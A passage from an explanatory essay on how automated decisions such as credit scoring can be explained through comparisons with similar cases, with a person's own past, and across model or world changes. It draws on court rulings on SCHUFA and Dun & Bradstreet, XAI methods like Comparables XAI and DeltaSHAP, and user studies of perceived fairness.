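The case also involved something like an other-person contrast. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's own, so that the customer could check whether what the firm told her was accurate. Langenbucher and Bauer describe this as a list of other consumers whom the firm had scored under the same rules. The Court of Justice did not give her a right to see such material directly. If a company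 believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides case by case how much the person may see. A company could claim that even a counterfactual would reveal trade secrets.

Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, argued in September that German civil courts had mostly carried on as before, despite the EU rulings on credit scoring. On October 21, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about what the credit bureau SCHUFA must tell people about their scores. SCHUFA won its appeals, and the court sent the cases back to one in Dresden for a new hearing.

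The court's reasoning was less favourable to SCHUFA than its ruling. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), if a score really decided whether someone got a contract, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. The required explanation is closer to feature attribution than to a counterfactual. People would learn what counted against them and how heavily, but they might still not know what would have changed the result.

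Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes that the court eased the burden of proof. If SCHUFA sends a bank someone's score and the bank refuses that person shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the cause. But Hubrig objects that people can demand the fuller explanation only after suffering a concrete disadvantage. Someone who wants to know how to improve their score before applying for a flat could not demand it until they had been refused one.

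The four cases also show how quickly an explanation can go out of date. They concern information that SCHUFA gave people in 2023. In spring 2026, SCHUFA began to replace the scoring model behind that information. Germany also adopted a new legal provision on scoring, which took effect on November 20. A full account of the old scores could still help the claimants challenge decisions based on those scores, but it may be a poor guide to their next application.

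## How does an explanation compare a decision with similar cases?

The bank can also search its records for the refused applicant most like Maria and point out what the two have in common. Suppose the closest match among this year's refused applicants is Daniel, who earns $62,000, has 3 years in his job and owes $12,000. He scored 31. The bank could tell Maria, "We also refused an applicant with 3 years in the job and a similar income and debt."

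This kind of explanation comes from case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing or adapting its solution. Lawyers in common-law countries argue in much the same way when they cite precedents. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes the main idea as treating similar cases similarly.

If a program decides by looking up past cases, showing the case it used is a faithful explanation. But Maria's bank decides by formula, and she would have scored 32 even if Daniel had never applied. His case illustrates how the formula treats people like her, but it did not affect her refusal. Models that learn from data are between these two kinds of system, because past cases shaped them but they don't look up those cases when making a new decision.

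### Brief and full versions

For Maria, the full version of this explanation would state Daniel's income, debt and job length. A brief version might mention only his 3 years in the job, which would suggest that job length was the reason for both refusals.

Ahn and colleagues wrote both versions for an imaginary loan applicant with a good credit score but no job. In the brief version, the most similar refused customer had a credit score 150 points lower, had $1,000 more in credit and was single. The full version added that this customer had always repaid loans on time and had no job or income. According to the counterfactual explanation for the same applicant, a job paying more than $40,000 would have got her the loan. The brief version therefore left out the feature that mattered, while the full version included it among details such as both women being single and in their mid-40s.

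### When a likeness explains

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory of structure mapping helps to separate similarities that explain from those that only reassure. Gentner argued that a good analogy carries over relations between things and drops most of their individual properties. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they mean that electrons go round the nucleus as planets go round the sun, not that the nucleus is yellow. People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one. The sun is hotter than the planets, but that doesn't explain why they orbit it, so the analogy leaves it out.

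Maria and Daniel have the same job length and similar incomes and debts, but both were refused because of how these features combine. Each applicant's points for income and job length, minus their debt, come to less than 40. The same rule would explain the refusal of someone who earns $90,000, has 1 year in the job and owes $15,000, because they would score 34. But a search that adds up differences feature by feature would never choose this person as a comparison for Maria.

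The bank could state directly how the two cases relate: "Daniel earned 43 points for his income and job record and lost 12 for his debt. You earned 42 and lost 10. We require 40." This would explain well why Maria was refused, but only because it includes the rule. The comparison with Daniel makes the rule easier to picture, but she could understand the refusal without it.

Without the rule, Maria mainly learns from the similar case that the bank didn't single her out. That is useful, but a bad rule can be applied as consistently as a good one. A bank that refused everyone from Maria's neighbourhood could easily point to a neighbour who was also refused. Chari and colleagues describe past cases as giving "compelling support for the system's conclusions", which is closer to justifying a decision than to explaining it. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* likewise recommends that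 an explanation ideally cover why one outcome was reached over another, instead of only presenting similar cases.

Some similar cases support a decision much more strongly than others. The bank's original answer to Maria cited an applicant refused in an earlier year, who earned $58,000 and owed $11,000. That applicant had a lower income and more debt than Maria, so the refusal is no reason to refuse her. Suppose the bank also refused Elena, who earns $68,000, has 3 years in the job, owes $9,000 and scored 37. If a higher income and a lower debt never hurt an applicant, Elena's refusal guarantees that Maria will be refused too. Elena's case is therefore the strongest support for refusing Maria, even though Elena is the least similar to her of the three refused applicants.

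Researchers in case-based reasoning had noticed this problem by 2004, when David McSherry warned that a shared feature may count against a prediction instead of strengthening it. *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, recounts this warning and describes a 2006 study by Dónal Doyle and colleagues, who selected cases closer to the boundary between two outcomes instead of the most similar ones. Participants found these cases more useful for decisions about admitting patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not for the two other kinds of decision in the study.

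### Adjusting for the differences

Daniel's case is harder to interpret than Elena's because he has a higher income than Maria but also more debt. To judge whether his refusal supports hers, Maria has to work out which difference counts for more, because a similar-case explanation doesn't show this.

To value a house, property valuers find similar houses that have sold, called comparables, and adjust each price for the differences. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies this practice to AI predictions. The method builds a chain of imaginary cases from each real example to the case the user wants to understand. It estimates how much the model's prediction changes at each link and adds these changes to the example's real value.

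The software fits the chain to the model's predictions as a series of straight-line segments. It also favours chains that are easy to read, with few changes at each step, no feature that changes twice, no reversals of direction and steps of similar size. These preferences make the chain somewhat less faithful to the model, so the researchers tested different settings to balance readability against faithfulness.

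In one of their illustrations, the starting point is a house that sold for $600,000. The adjustments, in rounded figures, are:

| Change to match the target house | Effect on price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

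A second house sold for $710,000, which the method adjusts to $662,300. It then weights the first house at 46% and the second at 54%, based on their similarity to the target, and estimates the target's price at $620,200.

The steps make it easier to question an explanation. Few people would believe that being 0.05 miles closer to downtown adds $44,800 to the value of a house. But the chain may be wrong rather than the model. The model predicted $554,400 for the first house and $504,600 for the target, a fall of $49,800, while the three steps add up to a fall of only $29,300. A user who objected to one of the steps might therefore be objecting to something the model didn't do.

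The same method could show Maria, step by step, why her score differs from Daniel's. Lowering his income to her $60,000 reduces the score from 31 to 30, and then lowering his debt to her $10,000 raises it to 32. She would learn that $1,000 of debt counts for twice as much as $1,000 of income. But she would learn nothing about job length, because she and Daniel both have 3 years, even though it could be the main reason both were refused.

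### Testing the adjustments

Zhang and colleagues first compared their method with three simpler ones in computer tests. One averaged the examples, giving more weight to those closest to the target, another fitted a straight-line formula through them, and a third adjusted each example in a single step. Their step-by-step method came closest to both the real values and the model's predictions. All four did worse when the examples were less similar to the target.

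The researchers then watched 25 students use some of these methods while thinking aloud. Some students who saw examples without adjustments relied on only the closest one or two. Several liked seeing one feature change at a time, and one said the smaller differences between the adjusted examples gave more confidence. Others found the steps "overwhelming", and students typically kept them hidden.

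The main experiment had 330 participants, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each person used one of the four methods and saw between one and four examples for each case. After four practice cases with the answers revealed, participants gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true value. The researchers took the middle of the range as the person's estimate and its width as a measure of certainty.

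People who saw step-by-step adjustments made smaller errors than the other groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). They also scored better on a combined measure that rewards ranges for being narrow and close to the truth (p < 0.0001). The three simpler methods did about equally well, so adjusting the examples in a single step had no clear benefit over leaving them unadjusted. Errors fell when people saw two examples instead of one, but rose between three and four. Participants did not rate the step-by-step method as significantly more helpful or easier to use.

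These results show that the adjustments help people estimate values, but are weaker evidence that people understand the model, because participants estimated the true price or salary rather than the model's prediction. The interface combined the examples into a single estimate, so someone could do better just by copying a more accurate number. One of the students in the earlier study checked that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then followed the system's figure. Every group in the main experiment saw examples, so the experiment did not test whether examples work better than a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation.

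Five property professionals reviewed the method and mostly liked it because it resembled their own work. One objected that the imaginary houses between the example and the target have no market price, so relying on them could add uncertainty. Another thought that a very large adjustment meant the houses were too different to compare. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend the method to ordinary people for everyday tasks, so it suits a loan officer better than Maria.

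### Do people think the comparison is fair?

An explanation can help someone make a good estimate and still seem an unfair basis for a decision. Two early studies asked people about this directly. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, compared four ways of explaining unfavourable decisions about loans, car insurance, promotions and other matters:

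- a list of how much each feature counted for or against the person
- the changes that would have led to a better result
- the percentage of people in the same age group, gender or other category who got the better result
- a similar person from the past

In one of their cases, an insurer doesn't offer its lowest price to a driver called Sarah. The similar-case explanation describes Claire, a previous customer of about the same age and experience who had an accident in the following year. Unlike Maria, who is told about Daniel, Sarah learns what later happened to Claire but not what price the insurer offered Claire. The explanation relies on Sarah accepting that Claire's accident is evidence about her own driving.

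Some of the 19 people who discussed such cases in the laboratory rejected that step. One said that a person's poor performance might have causes that do not apply to someone with a similar record. Another said that a past borrower who failed to repay might suddenly have become terminally ill. Others objected to any judgment based on statistics about other people.

Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In the first, they divided 325 people into five groups of 65 and showed each group 12 cases with one type of explanation, or with none. Participants rated, among other things, whether the process was fair, whether it used appropriate factors and whether the person deserved the result. The type of explanation mostly made no difference to the ratings. The exceptions were ratings of whether the factors were appropriate (p = 0.001) and of how fair the process was in loan cases, where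 the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046).

In the second experiment, another 65 people saw all four types of explanation applied to the same person, as if four lenders or insurers had each refused them. Now the type of explanation affected how fair participants rated the process for both loans (p < 0.001) and insurance (p = 0.004). It also affected their ratings of whether the factors were appropriate and, for loans, whether the person deserved the result. Participants consistently rated the similar case lower than the explanation of what would have changed the outcome, and sometimes lower than the others.

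Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, criticised this study for using explanations that were written by hand and not based on the same data. They instead trained a model on records of criminal defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend, and generated the same four types of explanation from it. They recruited 160 people online, about 40 for each type, and each person rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale.

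In one study, similar-case explanations usually described a group instead of one person. For a defendant called Iliana, participants learned that the data contained 10 people with identical features and that 6 of them had reoffended. This is more informative than showing only one of the 6, which would have hidden the 4 who did not reoffend. Describing the group also makes weak evidence easier to see. In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the model predicted.

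Dodge and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that people see similar-case explanations as generally less fair. Participants rated the similar cases lower than the list of feature effects (p = 0.06) and the percentages by category (p = 0.08), but neither difference reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Even these differences appeared only after the researchers took into account participants' existing views on machine learning and on using race in predictions.

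The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found weak or inconsistent differences between types of explanation when each person saw only one type. The clear result came from showing people all four types together. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one type repeatedly get used to it and pay more attention to the facts of each case, while seeing several types makes the differences stand out. If so, the differences would be more noticeable to someone comparing replies from several lenders than to someone who applies to a single bank.

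Participants in the studies also had different things to object to. Those who read about Claire could complain that she was only one person. Those who read about Iliana could complain that 60% was too low or that the group was too small. One of them thought it unfair to compare a defendant with only 22 others when little more than half had reoffended.

A low fairness rating can also be the right response, since an explanation should not make an unfair prediction seem fair. Dodge and colleagues deliberately included defendants for whom changing only their race would have reversed the prediction. These cases lay close to the model's decision boundary, so the people identical to the defendant were often split almost evenly between the two outcomes. Similar-case explanations seemed to make participants more aware of the unfairness than lists of feature effects did, although this difference was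 not significant either (p = 0.07).

### Later studies of conviction and error

Later experiments have tested whether similar cases convince people and help them notice mistakes. Gates and colleagues analysed how 89 people, most with a background in science or technology, responded to predictions about whether drinkers were over the legal alcohol limit. About half of the predictions were wrong, but participants weren't told which. They saw the most similar past case alone, with a table or text describing the similarities, or alongside the most similar case with the opposite result.

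On average, participants rated all four versions positively. Describing the similarities had no significant advantage over showing the case alone, perhaps because people could easily compare two evenings at a pub for themselves. Adding the opposite case made the explanation less convincing and reduced trust. The researchers had expected it to help people judge how far the similar case applied. However, half the predictions were wrong, so less trust was not necessarily a bad result.

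Choosing the right case may help more than describing it at length. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tested a method that looks for examples typical of the category a model has predicted, rather than just the closest ones. Non-experts who saw these examples were better at spotting the model's mistakes and took 12.9 seconds per judgment instead of 15.7, but they did not trust the system more or feel more satisfied with it. So people's opinion of an explanation may be a poor guide to how useful it is. None of these later results shows whether people think it fair to be compared with someone else.

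### Measuring oneself against others

Social comparison theory gives one reason why people pay so much attention to other people's results. Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people want to evaluate their own abilities and opinions, and that when they have no objective standard, they compare themselves with others, preferably people similar to them. Maria doesn't know the bank's formula, so she would naturally compare herself with someone like Daniel.

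Binns and colleagues cite similar evidence from research on human decisions, which found that people pay more attention to what others received than to information about how the decision was made. If that also holds for AI decisions, Maria might remember that the bank refused Daniel too and forget what it told her about her debt. The comparison would then affect her sense of fairness much more than her understanding.

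Her reaction could also depend on whom the bank chose to compare her with. Psychologists after Festinger distinguished comparisons with better-off people from comparisons with worse-off people. Hearing about Elena, who has a better record and still didn't get the loan, might comfort Maria or convince her that applying again is hopeless. Hearing about someone with a much worse record might offend her. Some participants told Ahn and colleagues that they didn't want to be compared with anyone.

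### Protecting the other person's privacy

Daniel has not agreed to let the bank use his finances to explain its decision to Maria, who might recognise him even without his name. The brief version reveals less about him than the full one, but Maria also learns less from it. Comparables XAI avoids much of this difficulty in its main example because house sales, unlike loan applications, are often public.

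One remedy is to describe a group. The three refused applicants, Daniel, Elena and the earlier one, have an average income of about $62,700, an average debt of about $10,700 and an average of 3 years in the job. Because the formula is a sum, someone with these figures would get the average of the three scores, about 32.7, and would also be refused. In a model whose features interact, the average of several refused people might describe someone the model would approve. A group of three is also too small to protect privacy, because anyone who knew two people's figures could work out the third person's from the averages.

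An explanation can also describe a group with percentages. Varasteh and colleagues imagine a music service explaining a recommendation by saying that 85% of the listeners most similar to the user had played the song, and 10% had played the song the user expected. That answer doesn't include any individual's listening history, but percentages can still reveal something about individuals when a group is small or everyone in it had the same outcome. If all 10 people identical to Iliana had reoffended, anyone who recognised one of them would know that person's outcome.

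The bank could also invent a similar applicant, check that the formula refuses them and tell Maria that the example is imaginary. This synthetic case would reveal nobody's finances as long as the bank didn't copy it too closely from a real record. It would show what the formula does with figures like hers, but not how the bank has treated real people, so it wouldn't offer the reassurance that makes a real case appealing.

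In the European Union, an explanation must also enable Maria to understand and challenge the decision, according to *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, a summary of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment by SCL, a British society for technology law. Showing her an anonymous or invented applicant would probably not be enough by itself, because she would know that the bank refuses people like her but not which of her own figures to dispute.

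## How does an explanation compare people with their own past?

Maria's application from last year gives the bank a real case to compare her with, and using it reveals nobody else's finances. The comparison also answers a question she is likely to ask, which is why the bank refused her now after approving her before. To explain the change, the bank can replace last year's figures with this year's and record how each replacement changes her score.

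| Feature | Last year | This year | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $68,000 | $60,000 | −4 |
| Years in the job | 2 | 3 | +4 |
| Debt | $0 | $10,000 | −10 |
| Score | 42 | 32 | −10 |

Debt is the main reason her score fell. The effects of her lower pay and her extra year in the job cancel out, so the new debt alone would have taken her from 42 to 32. The bank could tell her, "Your score fell by 10 points because you now owe $10,000. You also earn less than last year, but your extra year in the job made up for that."

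Maria's time in her job counts in her favour when she is compared with her own past, although it was her main problem when the bank compared her with its average applicant. An own-past contrast explains only what has changed, so Maria would not learn from it that three years in the job may still be short by the bank's standards.

Last year's figures are also a poor target for Maria. She owed nothing then and passed with 2 points to spare, so the comparison might suggest that she has to pay off all her debt, when reducing it to $2,000 would be enough.

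### Dividing the change when features interact

The order of the replacements doesn't affect how the change in Maria's score is divided between them, because the formula is a sum. If the bank instead multiplied a rating for income by a rating for stability, and Maria's ratings fell from 10 and 4 to 8 and 3, her score would fall from 40 to 24. The division of the 16 lost points between income and stability would then depend on which rating the bank changed first.

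| Order of change | Due to income | Due to stability |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then stability | (8 − 10) × 4 = −8 | 8 × (3 − 4) = −8 |
| Stability, then income | (8 − 10) × 3 = −6 | 10 × (3 − 4) = −10 |
| Average | −7 | −9 |

With only two applications on file, the bank has no reason to prefer either order, so it can average the results of both. This average is the Shapley value with Maria's application from last year as the reference case. If monthly records showed that her stability fell first, the bank could follow that order and report −10 for stability and −6 for income. This would describe how her score moved over the year, but the split would depend partly on which change happened to come first.

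A bank that already has an explanation for each year might save work by subtracting last year's from this year's. This gives the right answer for Maria's usual formula. Last year she got 34 points for income and 8 for job length, and lost none for debt. This year's figures are 30, 12 and −10, so the differences are −4 for income, +4 for job length and −10 for debt.

The shortcut is less reliable for the product. If the reference case in both years is an applicant with two ratings of zero, the Shapley value splits each year's score equally, giving each rating 20 last year and 12 this year. Subtracting gives −8 for each rating. The total is still −16, but the shares differ from −7 and −9 because both explanations compare Maria with the applicant who has zeros rather than directly with her past.

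A reference that changes between the two dates can distort the comparison more. Suppose the bank compares Maria with its average applicant each year, and the average debt rises from $5,000 to $12,000. Her debt would count as +5 points last year and +2 this year. Subtracting one from the other would suggest that the change in her debt had lowered her score by only 3 points, when it had lowered it by 10.

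Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, prove that subtraction accounts for the whole change if the reference stays fixed and the attribution method meets two conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, and the explanation of a difference between two outputs must equal the difference between their explanations. Some methods don't meet these conditions, and the researchers found that subtracting the results of one of them, Dynamask, gave misleading explanations. Their general solution is to treat the change as a single output:

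change = model's output for the new data − model's output for the old data

Any method that can explain one prediction can then explain the change directly. The researchers adapted 14 existing methods in this way.

### Turbines, patients and advertisements

Much of this work comes from monitoring, where a model repeatedly assesses the same machine or patient. *Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes models that predict when wind turbine brake pads will fail. The models were accurate, but the engineers could have trouble answering questions such as why a prediction had changed drastically over a weekend.

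Wang's software lets users choose two dates and shows how the feature values, the prediction and each feature's contribution differ. In one example, a turbine's estimated chance of failure fell by 5.5 percentage points between January 10 and January 30, 2020. Each of the three features whose contributions changed most had gone from raising the estimate to lowering it, or the reverse.

A contribution can change while the feature stays the same, because it also depends on the other features. In the example of the two ratings, a lower stability rating makes each point of income count for less. Wang recommends looking closely at cases where a contribution changes a lot but the feature and the prediction barely change. The thesis's suggestions for future work include evaluating whether the explanations help people.

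In hospitals, the direction of a change can matter more than the latest figure. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the *Delta-XAI* researchers, gives the example of a patient with a 40% risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If the risk was 70% before, the patient is improving, but if it was 10%, the patient is getting much worse. An explanation of the 40% alone might not show a doctor which features caused the improvement or decline.

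DeltaSHAP runs the model with and without a patient's newest measurements and divides the difference in predicted risk among those measurements. It samples different orders of adding the measurements and averages the results, as in the Shapley calculation. Each measurement gets a positive or negative share, and the shares add up to the change in predicted risk. When a measurement is missing, the software can carry forward the patient's last known value, so the explanation compares the patient with their own past.

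On one set of hospital records, DeltaSHAP scored up to 62% better than earlier methods and took 33% less time. The tests removed the features that each method ranked as most or least important and measured how the predictions changed. This shows how well the explanations match the model, but not whether they help doctors make better decisions.

The later *Delta-XAI* paper shows why carrying values forward is useful. On a measure of how unrealistic the resulting data were, replacing removed readings with zeros scored 0.840, while carrying the last reading forward scored 0.093. The paper's own method, SWING, also starts from the patient's earlier readings and moves through the real readings in between, much as a bank could follow Maria's monthly records. It did better than the adapted methods across a range of data and models.

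SWING works on a sliding window of recent data, and the researchers require the two windows it compares to overlap so that they share some context. This suits a patient whom a hospital checks every hour better than a bank customer who applies once a year. The researchers also mention falling credit scores as a change people want explained, but a bank could not use the method on two applications far apart in time without adapting it.

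*DynSurvX* (2026) deals with longer histories, updating its explanation of a patient's predicted survival as new measurements arrive. It first treats the whole history of each measurement, such as all the blood pressure readings so far, as one feature. It then works out when the contributions to the prediction arose, without analysing every reading in the same detail. With this method, Maria would learn that the debt she took on in the spring lowered her score, not just that her debt did.

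Explaining a change in a real-world outcome is harder than explaining a change in a model's prediction, because some of the change may be chance. Sharma and colleagues studied the average number of advertisements that a system matched to each web search. They built a model of how searches and advertisers' demand in about 250 categories affect this average. To estimate the effect of one input, they set it back to its value on an earlier day and kept the day's unexplained variation fixed. They repeated this with different combinations of the other inputs and averaged the effects.

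On December 4, 2021, the average was about 1% higher than a week before. Changes in advertisers' demand had raised it by 6.5%, while changes in what people searched for had lowered it by 5.6%. A small overall change can therefore result from large changes in opposite directions. Maria's lower pay and longer job record are a partial example.

The researchers also warn against assuming that the input that changed most was the main cause, since each input's effect depends on the others. In simulations where they knew the main cause, their method identified it almost every time when demand had changed and in 70–80% of cases when the number of searches had changed. None of the simpler methods identified it more than 50% of the time.

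### Changes in the person, the model and the world

A different result doesn't always mean the person has changed. In the earlier example of a higher pass mark, the bank refused Maria on finances it would have accepted a month before, so attributing the refusal to her actions would be wrong.

Maria's finances and the bank's rule can also change at the same time. If the pass mark rose from 30 to 40 while Maria's score fell from 42 to 32, the bank could separate the two causes by applying each year's rule to each year's finances.

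| | Last year's pass mark, 30 | This year's pass mark, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's finances, score 42 | Approved | Approved |
| This year's finances, score 32 | Approved | Refused |

Neither change alone would have led to a refusal. Averaging over the two possible orders of the changes assigns half of the difference in outcome to Maria's finances and half to the bank's rule. An explanation that mentioned only her debt would leave out the bank's part in the result. To make the comparison, the bank has to keep last year's rule as well as her old application.

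Learned models can change in less visible ways than a pass mark. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (2021), which describes the needs of the European Central Bank, warns that retraining can change the explanation for an unchanged case. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) finds that, for attribution methods whose contributions match the model's output, such changes follow directly from model updates and changes in the data. It proposes software to detect them.

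*ReasonX* tested this with one simulated update. It split an income dataset in half, trained a small decision tree on each half and applied both trees to the same person. Some of the conditions that would change the first tree's prediction no longer held in full for the second. If a bank had given those conditions as advice, the person could have followed it without getting the result they wanted.

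Some monitoring systems switch models by design. In one of Wang's examples, a model that looks 20 days ahead predicts on January 1 whether a turbine's brake pad will fail on January 21. On January 11, a second model, which looks 10 days ahead, makes another prediction for January 21. The turbine has ten more days of data by then, but the model is also different, so comparing the two lists of contributions would not show how much of the change came from the turbine.

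*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) describes a method that produces readable rules for the groups of cases where two versions of a model disagree. A bank could use these rules to check whether an update mainly affected people with short job records. But Maria wants to know why her own prediction changed, and the paper leaves explanations for individual people to future work.

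Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that explanations should address the difference between two versions directly. They imagine a medical chatbot that should tell people with urgent symptoms to seek immediate help. The original version does so 85% of the time, and a version with more medical training does so 90% of the time. After its developers instruct it to reason step by step, the figure drops to 20%.

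An explanation of the last version alone might show that it gives a lot of weight to words such as "mild" and "wait", but it could not show whether the earlier versions did the same. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore want explanations to cover both versions and the change the developers made between them. Researchers should also test whether reversing the suspected cause restores the old behaviour, and use placebo changes to rule out effects that any further training would have.

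Their proposal is mainly for auditors and developers, and their standards are much stricter than a bank would need for a new pass mark. The same principle still applies to a retrained credit model. Listing Maria's contributions under the old and new models would show that the weight on debt had risen, but not why retraining had raised it.

The world can also change while the person and the model stay the same. In the earlier example of the late driver, snow caused the delay, not the driver's habits or the software. Varasteh and colleagues make a similar distinction for recommendations. These may change because the context is temporarily different, such as the time of day or the user's location, or because the user's tastes have gradually changed. If someone gets different music because they are on a train, an explanation that described a change in taste would mislead them.

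Changes in the world often affect a decision by changing the person's own figures. If Maria's employer cut everyone's pay and she borrowed money to cover her bills, the calculation would still attribute 10 points to debt and only 4 to income. This correctly describes the formula, but the pay cut also caused the debt. The bank would need a causal model of her finances to discover that.

Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, use causal models to trace changes in data over time. They include time as a variable and look for the features it affects directly. In their example, a timer turns on a sprinkler, which makes the ground wet. The ground changes over the day, but only because the sprinkler does. They prove that reversing such a change requires controlling every feature that time affects directly. The method explains changes across a whole dataset,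 so it could help a bank understand falling incomes among its applicants, but it would not establish why Maria borrowed.

Lenders can also check whether the reasons for their decisions are changing across applicants. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) trains a new credit model for each year and calculates each feature's contribution for a sample of that year's applicants. It then compares the overall pattern of contributions, the ranking of the features and the top features between consecutive years. If these changed suddenly, differences between applicants' current and past results might be due to the model as much as to the applicants.

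Stefanowski (2026) cautions in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that explanation methods designed for fixed data and a fixed model can give outdated or misleading results when both change. Comparing a person with their own past is especially prone to this problem because it always involves two dates. The bank should therefore check whether its rule has changed before it attributes a different decision to a change in Maria.

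### How people respond to their past selves

In 1977 the psychologist Stuart Albert extended Festinger's ideas about comparing oneself with others to comparisons with oneself at other times. His temporal comparison theory proposes that people prefer to compare themselves with their recent past, and that comparison with a worse past self can improve their self-image. *The role of comparison processes in maintenance goals* also describes looking back at a worse past self as self-enhancement. Maria's comparison does the opposite, because she was better off last year.

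Zell and Alicke (2009), in *Self-Evaluative Effects of Temporal and Social Comparison*, tested how people use comparisons with one's own past and with other people. They gave students five tests over ten weeks that supposedly measured sensitivity to other people's feelings. They gave the students made-up scores that steadily rose or fell, and told them they were above average, average or below average. Other students read one person's results and judged that person. The study had 310 participants.

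On a scale from 0 to 10, students whose own scores rose rated themselves at 6.13 on average, compared with 5.33 for those whose scores fell. Observers rated the two groups almost the same, at 5.40 and 5.47. Students and observers both gave higher ratings to people who were above average than to those below, with averages of 6.12 and 4.87. A loan officer might therefore see little significance in a change that matters a lot to Maria.

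When the scores fell, the students judged themselves about as favourably as the observers did. Zell and Alicke conclude that people use news of improvement to think better of themselves but don't dwell on decline. However, no group had steady scores, so the experiment can't show exactly how much a rise helped or a fall hurt. The students also followed their results for ten weeks, while the observers saw them all at once. If the conclusion is right, Maria may accept that she has less money without thinking worse of herself as a borrower.

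Later research casts some doubt on self-flattery as the motive. *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (2024) reports six experiments with 1,796 people. The researchers expected people to be most negative about qualities that only their past selves had, because good qualities tend to be reinforced over time and bad ones don't. The results matched this prediction, and the researchers found no evidence that people were distorting their past to feel better. Whatever the cause, an explanation that describes the past Maria as the better applicant may go against how people usually see their own development.

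People do seem to think it fairer to be compared with their own past than with others. Chun, Brockner and De Cremer (2018) found this in four studies of performance evaluations, reported in *How temporal and social comparisons in performance evaluation affect fairness perceptions*. Comparisons with the past seemed fairer because people felt that the evaluator was treating them as individuals. This may help explain why people who object to being compared with strangers like explanations that compare them with their own past.

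But in those studies the evaluation itself used the comparison. Maria's bank uses only her current figures and would have given her 32 points even if she had never applied before. Wang makes the same point about a turbine model that treats two records of one turbine as separate cases. An explanation based on Maria's history could make her feel that the bank had considered her personally, although it had only run its formula twice. The bank could avoid this by telling her that last year's figures illustrate the change and played no part in the decision.

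People also differ in how much they compare themselves with their own past, so one customer's interest in an explanation based on that comparison is a weak guide to another's. *Adults have rather stable, yet domain-specific tendencies in social and temporal comparisons* describes these habits as fairly stable in each person but different across areas of life. Someone who often compares their health with last year's may not do the same with their finances.

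### Choosing a moment in the past

A first-time applicant has no earlier result to compare with. If the bank has always refused someone, it cannot compare their latest refusal with a past approval, but it could still show them how their score has changed. These applicants may need an explanation most, since they have never seen what a successful application looks like.

The bank also has to store old applications that its formula no longer needs, while a counterfactual explanation needs only Maria's current application. The old records could reveal past debts or periods of low pay if they leaked, and a mistake in one would produce a false account of what had changed. If last year's record wrongly left out a $10,000 debt, Maria would hear that she had taken on new debt when she had owed the same amount all along.

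Even an accurate record may come from an unusual time. Sharma and colleagues normally compare a day with the same day of the previous week, because searches follow a weekly pattern. They therefore compared December 4 with a day in the week of Black Friday, when the number of matched advertisements was already unusually high. The rise from that day was 1%, which made December 4 look more ordinary than it was. They suggest going back two weeks in such cases.

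The choice of comparison is just as important for Maria. Her score is 10 points lower than a year ago, mainly because of debt. It is 6 points higher than when she applied six months ago, and 4 of those points come from paying off debt. The bank could use the first comparison to explain the refusal and the second to encourage her to keep going. If it gave her only one, that choice would affect whether she saw her debt as the problem or as a sign of progress.

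## Which comparisons do people prefer?

Maria's bank could produce any of these comparisons but probably wouldn't send her all of them. Miller expected laypeople to find contrastive answers more intuitive and more valuable than complete ones. When Ahn and colleagues asked people to rank six forms of explanation, the complete explanation came first overall, though not for a refused loan. Several other experiments favour contrast, and the results differ partly because the studies compared different things.

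### Six explanations of one decision

Ahn and colleagues recruited 839 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They ran the survey in three rounds between January and April 2022 and published the results in 2025. One round recruited only people aged 55 and over, who are scarce on such websites. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped questions or barely changed the default ranking, which left 698 people.

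Each participant read one of six scenarios, assigned at random: a refused loan, a late arrival, a warning of a high risk of a heart condition, a reassuring medical result, a welcome film recommendation or an unwelcome one. About 116 people read each scenario. Participants then read all six explanations of the decision in random order and ranked them by overall preference and by how sufficient, understandable, trustworthy and useful they were.

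Across all scenarios, the complete explanation ranked highest on every measure, and the brief similar-case explanation ranked lowest. Second to last was the counterfactual explanation for sufficiency and understandability, and the full similar-case explanation for trustworthiness and usefulness.

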